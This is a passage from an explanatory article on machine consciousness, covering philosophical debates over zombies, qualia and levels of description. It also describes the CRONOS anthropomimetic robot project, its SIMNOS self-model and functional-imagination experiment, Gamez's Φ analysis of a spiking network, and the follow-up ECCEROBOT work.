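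Blackmore thought a machine could acquire the same illusion only if it could imitate and belonged to a community of other imitators. The humanoid robot Cog could copy a nod but little else, so she expected it never to acquire the illusion. She thought robots like Steels's, which copy one another's sounds, were more promising. She expected such machines to invent a word for "I", attribute beliefs and possessions to it, and eventually start puzzling over their own consciousness.

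Someone could test that prediction, but a positive result would mainly explain why creatures believe they have inner selves. Blackmore suspects that memes distort consciousness rather than constitute it. Her tentative evidence is that meditators often report losing the sense of self while their awareness deepens. She concedes that, on this view, the underlying consciousness "remains unexplained".

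Susan Blackmore rejects the global workspace theory behind IDA because it assumes that there is always a correct answer to what is "in" consciousness, as if consciousness were a container. She also objects more generally that someone could build a machine with a global workspace and still have no way to find out whether it was conscious, so the theory must be "tested by other means than making such machines". The same goes for a robot with a self-model. This general objection seems too pessimistic about functional consciousness, though, because building the machine would at least show whether a workspace can do the jobs that the theory gives it.

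Thompson complained that the engineers had made the task easier by changing what counts as consciousness. He wrote that before they can grant consciousness to machines, they "first labour to subtract it from humans". This is a fair criticism of anyone who defines consciousness as a set of functions and then claims that a machine has it. It does not apply to Steels, who says plainly that a working model of the inner voice leaves felt experience unexplained. Sloman and Chrisley would deny that they had subtracted anything.

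### Is anything left over?

Philosophers often put this disagreement in terms of zombies, imaginary beings that behave and are organised just as we are but feel nothing. If zombies make sense, an explanation of how the mind is organised leaves something out. Sloman and Chrisley, in a line that Legg quotes, reply that "it is not clear that anything intelligible is left over". Harnad disagrees, saying that when a sceptic doubts that a robot feels, "we all know exactly what difference the sceptic is talking about".

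Sloman and Chrisley explain why the difference seems so obvious with the example of a robot that monitors its own internal states and sorts them into categories it develops for itself. Its labels for those states get their meaning from their place in its own system of labels, so it cannot convey that meaning to another robot, even one with the same design and history. The robot might well conclude that it has private, indescribable experiences, and an engineer could trace how it reached that conclusion. Sloman and Chrisley suggest that human puzzlement about qualia has a similar source.

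Harnad could object that this only explains why the robot talks about feelings, and talking is a kind of doing. But if feelings have no causal power, feeling cannot have caused his own conviction that it is something extra. Whatever produces that conviction in him would also produce it in a zombie. He could still be right, but his appeal to what "we all know" would be much weaker evidence than it sounds.

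Sloman and Chrisley also do not have to say that nobody feels anything. In some of his arguments, the philosopher Daniel Dennett concludes that there are no qualia because nothing is intrinsic, ineffable, private and immediate, as qualia are supposed to be. Chrisley and Sloman (2016) observe that people rarely justify this step. Whales existed even when people wrongly believed they were fish, and qualia could likewise exist even if people have false beliefs about them.

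Prinz's objection is harder for Sloman and Chrisley to answer. Two programs can make identical chess moves by different methods, and an engineer can describe each program in more or less detail. So even if a mind is a virtual machine, they still have to say how closely a robot's virtual machine must match a human's before the robot can be in pain. They could reply that different precise concepts will pick out different levels of detail, and that no further fact makes one level the right one. That reply is consistent but hard to believe about pain, because whether a robot with a trapped arm is in agony does not seem to depend on which concept we adopt.

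The question of levels still divides philosophers. In a thought experiment by Chalmers, a surgeon replaces your neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. Chalmers argues that if your experience were fading, you would notice and act differently. Since the chips keep your behaviour the same, he concludes that your experience must survive. Prinz would question whether you would have to notice. Others, including Ned Block, Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith, argue that such chips are probably impossible. Neurons also influence one another through processes such as the diffusion of nitric oxide, and a device that reproduced all their effects might have to reproduce much of their chemistry.

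Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) lists Block, Godfrey-Smith and Seth among the prominent theorists who think conscious AI is very far off, if it is possible at all. It also cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, of whom 25% expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70% by 2100. The survey suggests that optimism like that expressed at Banbury is still common among people who work on AI, though they are no better able than anyone else to observe what a machine feels.

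Researchers who design tests for consciousness now often treat a positive result as a reason for more confidence, which later evidence could overturn. The problem that led Prinz to think confirmation impossible also affects this more modest aim. Designers have to check their tests on humans, and perhaps on animals that resemble them. In all of these the algorithms run in living cells, so a test that works perfectly on them could still give the wrong result for a robot.

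## What did the CRONOS project build and find?

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council awarded Holland a three-year grant for CRONOS. The team at the University of Essex included Richard Newcombe, David Gamez, Hugo Gravato Marques and Rob Knight, who built the robot. The psychologists Tom Troscianko and Iain Gilchrist of the University of Bristol also took part. According to the successor project, ECCEROBOT, CRONOS stands for "Conscious Robot (Or Near Offer) System".

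The team wanted a robot that could develop a model of itself. Holland and Knight (2006) explain in *The Anthropomimetic Principle* that they chose a human-like body because human consciousness is "the only consciousness about which we have any reliable information". This is sensible, because if nobody knows which features of a human matter, copying more of them makes it less likely that an important one is missing. But they copied only the mechanics, so CRONOS had no gut, heart or bloodstream to monitor. That omission may matter, because Damasio traces the sense of self partly to the brain's monitoring of the body's interior.

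About 70 major humanoid robot projects were under way at the time, and almost all put conventional motors and gears inside a human outline. Holland and Knight called their alternative "anthropomimetic", meaning it copies the skeleton, muscles and tendons as well as the shape.

### Plastic bones and screwdriver motors

Knight moulded the bones by hand from Polymorph, a plastic that softens at 60°C, sets again at around 30°C and looks like bone when cold. He could make a ball-and-socket joint by pressing the soft plastic around a metal ball.

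The muscles use motors of the kind found in electric screwdrivers. Each motor winds in kiteline, which hardly stretches, and the kiteline pulls on a bone through elastic cord made for boats. A standard motor can pull with more than 520 newtons, about the weight of a 53-kilogram person. In a statement in the Science Museum Group's *CRONOS/ECCE1, the first anthropomimetic robot*, Holland says he had the idea and found the money, but that CRONOS was "essentially Rob's creation".

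Like real muscles, the robot's muscles could pull but not push, so most joints needed muscles that worked against each other. If you tense your biceps and triceps together, your elbow stays where it is but becomes stiffer. CRONOS could not stiffen its joints this way. Marques, Jäntsch and colleagues explain why in *ECCE1*, writing about a rebuilt version of the robot. The cord in each muscle stretches in proportion to the force on it, so tightening both sides leaves the joint as springy as before. The researchers did not know how much this would matter.

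CRONOS has a single eye in the middle of its head, which makes visual processing much simpler. Holland and Knight defend this by saying that around 20% of people do not combine the images from their two eyes, yet perform normally on visual tasks. Gamez (2008), in *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines*, a PhD thesis from the project, puts the figure at 2–4%. The software keeps the centre of the image sharp and blurs the edges, as human vision does, so the eye has to point accurately. This is hard because the eye sits on an elastic body that wobbles whenever any part of it moves. Holland and Knight welcomed the difficulty because the human brain must have solved the same problem.

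### Why a human-like body needs prediction

If you push CRONOS's arm down, the elbow flexes, the shoulder moves, and the spine bends and twists. Similarly, when a motor jerks a single joint, the elastic cords spread the force through the skeleton, and the whole body appears to move fluidly. Holland and Knight call this "passive coordination" because no controller coordinates the joints.

The drawback is that any change in load also spreads through the whole body. When the robot holds a weight, the same command sends its arm along a different path to a different stopping place. The controller has to allow for the weight in advance to get the arm to the right place. Holland and Knight doubted that correcting errors as they arose would be enough, and expected almost every movement to need prediction.

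Marques, Newcombe and Holland (2007) studied the problem in simulation. They set the muscle commands in advance to hold an arm in position, then changed the load. Adding feedback considerably reduced the lasting error. Reactive correction can therefore help a lot when an arm only has to stay still, but it comes too late if a movement has already gone wrong, for example if the arm has hit a glass.

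This is probably the best support that the robot's body gave to Holland's argument. Unlike a stiff industrial arm, an elastic body follows a noticeably different path when it holds a small weight, so an agent with such a body has a practical use for a model of it.

Published counts of the robot's degrees of freedom differ. Holland and Knight (2006) list 28 powered degrees of freedom for a version with one arm: 3 for the eye, 6 for the head and neck, 14 for the arm and hand, and 5 for the waist. A second arm would add 14, giving the total of 42 that Marques, Knight and colleagues (2008) report in *An anthropomimetic robot with imagination*. "Degrees of freedom" normally means independent ways of moving, but the 2006 list is closer to a count of motors. The elbow, for example, only bends and straightens, yet the list has separate entries for the triceps and brachialis, which oppose each other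 there.

### SIMNOS, the simulated body

The team also built SIMNOS, a physics simulation of CRONOS and its surroundings. It has 41 spring-like muscles and replaces complicated bone shapes with simple ones, such as cylinders with the same dimensions and mass distribution. An ordinary computer could run it in roughly real time with 300 other objects in the scene. According to Gamez, SIMNOS moves much as CRONOS does and is similarly hard to control.

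SIMNOS served as the self-model in Holland's hypothesis and the simulated surroundings as the world model, but engineers had written both. Holland and Goodman had planned to make a robot's world harder and watch its models develop, and in 2006 Holland and Knight still described the aim as a robot that could develop a self-model. SIMNOS could show whether having a self-model helps a robot, but not whether a robot that needed to act intelligently would develop one.

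### The functional imagination experiment

The main experiment on the real robot tested what the team called functional imagination. In *A Modelling Framework for Functional Imagination*, Marques, Holland and Newcombe define this as an agent's ability to simulate its own behaviour, predict what it would sense as a result, and benefit from doing so.

CRONOS had to knock over an object on a table. The team had it try possible actions in SIMNOS first. The simulated body carried out each action in a simulated version of the scene, and the computer drew the result as an image, which the robot's sensory system then evaluated. Once the robot had found an action that worked in simulation, it repeated it with its real arm.

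SIMNOS made the prediction in Holland's selection rule, and the visual check supplied its value. Marques and colleagues wanted the robot to judge imagined scenes the way it judged real ones, so they used the visual check even though reading the object's position directly from the simulation would have been easier. They were following evidence that people imagine things with much the same mechanisms they use to perceive and act.

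Marques and colleagues call the experiment a success, though their abstract gives no number of trials or success rate. Knocking an object over is also fairly easy, because the hand can hit it in many places and at many speeds. Even so, a hand-built model was accurate enough to choose an action for a body that is very hard to control. The researchers were cautious about what this meant for consciousness, subtitling their paper "one step closer to machine consciousness?" and offering the robot as a platform for developing the self-model further.

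In *Functional Embodied Imagination and Episodic Memory*, Holland and Marques considered extending the same design to memories of particular events, since people seem to reconstruct such memories using processes similar to those behind imagination.

### Gamez's search for consciousness in a neural network

Gamez studied a simpler action, moving SIMNOS's eye towards a red or a blue cube. He built a network of 17,544 simulated neurons with 698,625 connections. The neurons signal with brief spikes, as biological neurons do. The network learns how eye movements change what the eye sees. It can then block its visual input and motor output while it simulates possible movements. A layer that Gamez labelled "Emotion" responds to the predicted sights, and the network uses this response to avoid sights that produce a negative response. Gamez did not use the real CRONOS because the team had not finished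 connecting it in time.

Gamez then worked out which parts of the network would be conscious if each of three theories were true.

The first was the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's information integration theory, which links consciousness to a quantity called Φ (phi). To calculate it, you divide a group of neurons into two parts, A and B. You make A fire at random and measure how much information about A's activity reaches B, then do the same from B to A, and add the results:

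EI = MI(random A; B) + MI(random B; A)

Here EI is effective information and MI is mutual information, which is how much you can learn about one part from the state of the other. You repeat this for every way of dividing the group. Φ is the EI at the weakest division, which you find by comparing the divisions after adjusting for their size.

Suppose two on-off units each copy the other. Each passes one bit to its partner, so the pair has a Φ of 2. Now suppose there are two such pairs with no connection between them. Dividing the four units into the original pairs gives an EI of 0, so the group of four has a Φ of 0, however active each pair is. Tononi holds that the conscious part of a system is its main complex, the group with the highest Φ.

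The main complex Gamez found had 91 neurons, about 0.5% of the network, and a Φ of 103. It contained all of a layer called "Inhibition", most of "Emotion" and a few neurons from other layers. The calculation was approximate, because even 91 neurons can be divided in two in more than 10²⁶ ways. Some groups of neurons reached a Φ of 129 before growing past the search's size limit, so a fuller search might have found a different main complex.

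The second theory was Igor Aleksander's. By then he was putting most weight on depiction, the first of the five axioms, which requires a system to combine what it senses with information about its own movements. Gamez fed random activity into the network and found neurons in two layers, "Red Sensorimotor" and "Blue Sensorimotor", that carried both kinds of information.

The third was Metzinger's, which sets eleven constraints on conscious experience:

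1. Global availability: the system can attend to the content, think about it and use it to guide action.
2. Window of presence: events appear within a single "now".
3. Integration into a coherent global state: everything belongs to one world.
4. Convolved holism: wholes contain smaller wholes, as a street contains houses and a house contains windows.
5. Dynamicity: things last and change over time.
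6. Perspectivalness: experience comes from the point of view of a self.
7. Transparency: the system cannot recognise its model as a model.
8. Offline activation: content can occur without sensory input, as it does in dreams and plans.
9. Representation of intensities: a sound can be loud or quiet, and a pain mild or severe.
10. Homogeneity of simple content: a plain patch of colour has no visible grain.
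11. Adaptivity: the mental content arose through natural selection.

Metzinger treats consciousness as a matter of degree. A system that met only the second, third and seventh constraints would have a minimal experience, the bare presence of a world. The third constraint concerns integration, so Gamez also used the Φ measurements when applying Metzinger's theory.

The last constraint is awkward for any robot, because engineers, not natural selection, design robots. Metzinger supports it with the philosopher Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact copy of Davidson that lightning creates by accident. Metzinger accepts that Swampman would have the same felt experience as Davidson but calls its consciousness weaker because it has no evolutionary history. I think Gamez is right to object that calling it weaker is pointless if the experience is the same.

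All three theories implied that parts of the network were conscious, but not the same parts. Tononi's main complex included only a few neurons from Red Sensorimotor and none from Blue Sensorimotor, the layers where Gamez found depiction. Gamez hoped that researchers would eventually compare such predictions with a system's own reports. This network could only move an eye, so it could not help anyone choose between the theories.

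Gamez also could not say how conscious the network was in absolute terms, because nobody had calibrated the measures on normal, waking people. There was therefore no human value to compare with a Φ of 103. Calibration would be very hard, since a network of under 18,000 neurons was already too large for an exact calculation and a human brain has tens of billions.

Φ also has deeper problems. Gamez cites work by Seth and colleagues showing that engineers can design simple networks with any Φ value, and that the value can depend on the units used to describe a system. However, Lee and colleagues found in 2007 that electrical recordings from eight sites showed more integration in conscious people than in unconscious ones. This is some evidence that integration is related to consciousness in humans, but it does not help much in interpreting a score of 103 for a robot's eye controller.

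### What the project did not reach

Holland told Evans-Pughe that most of the time went on "building the infrastructure". The team needed a robot, an internal model, and a way for the robot to look at the world, put what it saw into the model and use the model to make decisions. After that, they hoped to "turn it loose and see what it did and what it preferred doing". They did not reach that point until a year after the project officially ended.

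Holland said they had not met any insurmountable obstacles. But they still had to get CRONOS to move around freely and reliably while SIMNOS ran "inside" it and tried out alternatives. They would then face "another mountain of engineering work" on the parts of SIMNOS that represent itself. Holland's hypothesis concerned those parts, so the project ended without testing it.

The neuroscientist Geraint Rees raised a more basic objection in the same article. He noted that supercomputers simulate the weather in great detail, but "no-one actually thinks the weather is IN the computer", and asked why a computer running a model of consciousness should be conscious, though he did not rule it out.

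Evans-Pughe prints no reply from the project, but Holland's view suggests one. A simulated calculation is still a calculation, even though simulated rain is not wet. If the human self is a model that the brain runs, a robot's self-model might be the same kind of thing rather than a picture of it. In a later talk, which Conscious Entities discussed in 2017, Holland said that "your real self is just as fake as your imagined self".

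This reply works only if experience depends on the model and not on what runs it, which Rees questioned. The objection is also a problem for Gamez's result, because he calculated Φ from the connections between simulated neurons, while the processors and memory running the simulation are connected quite differently. Gamez recognised this problem and suggested that future work analyse memory addresses as well as neurons.

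### From consciousness to movement control

ECCEROBOT received about €3 million from the European Union and had partners in Britain, Germany, Switzerland, Serbia and France. CORDIS's *Anthropomimetic robot with the inner human body structure and mechanisms* lists three goals: to build such a robot, to characterise and control its movements, and to use its human-like body to produce "some human-like cognitive features". The goals do not include consciousness, which Holland planned to return to afterwards with better modelling technology.

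The first robot, ECCE1, was CRONOS with 43 motors and two different shoulders. The left shoulder copied the human shoulder blade and collarbone, while the right used three ordinary hinges, so the team could compare them. The ECCEROBOT team also kept simulating first. In their design, sensor readings update a model of the robot, a graphics processor runs the model faster than real time, and the best sequence of commands goes to the real muscles.

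The robots were difficult to control. *Toward Anthropomimetic Robotics* (Wittmeier, Alessandro and colleagues, 2013) describes four torsos the team built, the last with 54 motors, and six approaches it developed to control them. In one experiment, a simulated torso with about 36 muscles learned to reach for objects in random positions. It started with rough movements that the researchers had written by hand, then combined and adjusted them according to how well they had worked. After practice, it hit the target in 76% of trials, but it was less reliable with higher targets and could rarely slow its hand enough to grasp anything.

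The researchers tested these approaches only in simulation or on small rigs because the full-sized robot lacked some of the necessary sensors, including ones for joint angles. They found a human-like body much easier to build than to control, and after more than three years they wrote that they had "barely scratched the real potential" of the approach.

Internal simulation was more practical on simpler robots. In an article on Robohub, Alan Winfield describes a "consequence engine" that Christian Blum, a visiting PhD student, got running in real time on the e-puck, a small wheeled robot. The robot simulates each possible next action and examines the consequences before it moves, so it can avoid unsafe actions. Winfield was interested in robots that could be ethical or self-aware. The e-puck's body is nothing like a human's, so internal simulation can be useful without artificial bones and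 muscles.

### Holland's later statements

When a blogger wrote about the talk on Conscious Entities in 2017, Holland replied in the comments that the talk was five years old and that the blogger had misdescribed the central idea. He said that the position of the self-model among the models of the world and of the interactions between them was what mattered, and that an internal model of the world was not enough. Researchers could examine that position in a robot, he said.

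He also wrote that he did not think intelligence and consciousness had "much more in common than their dependence on modelling". This was a clear change from Banbury, where he and Goodman had started from the apparent link between the two.

Holland, then 70, joked that he could not wait half a century to meet the conscious robot he had promised to people under thirty. He was setting up a company, Conscious Machines Ltd, at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, with a project "similar but far from identical" to the one in the talk. He also predicted that within three years all the major AI businesses would have machine consciousness teams working with real or virtual robots. That deadline passed in 2020 without such teams becoming standard at the major AI companies.
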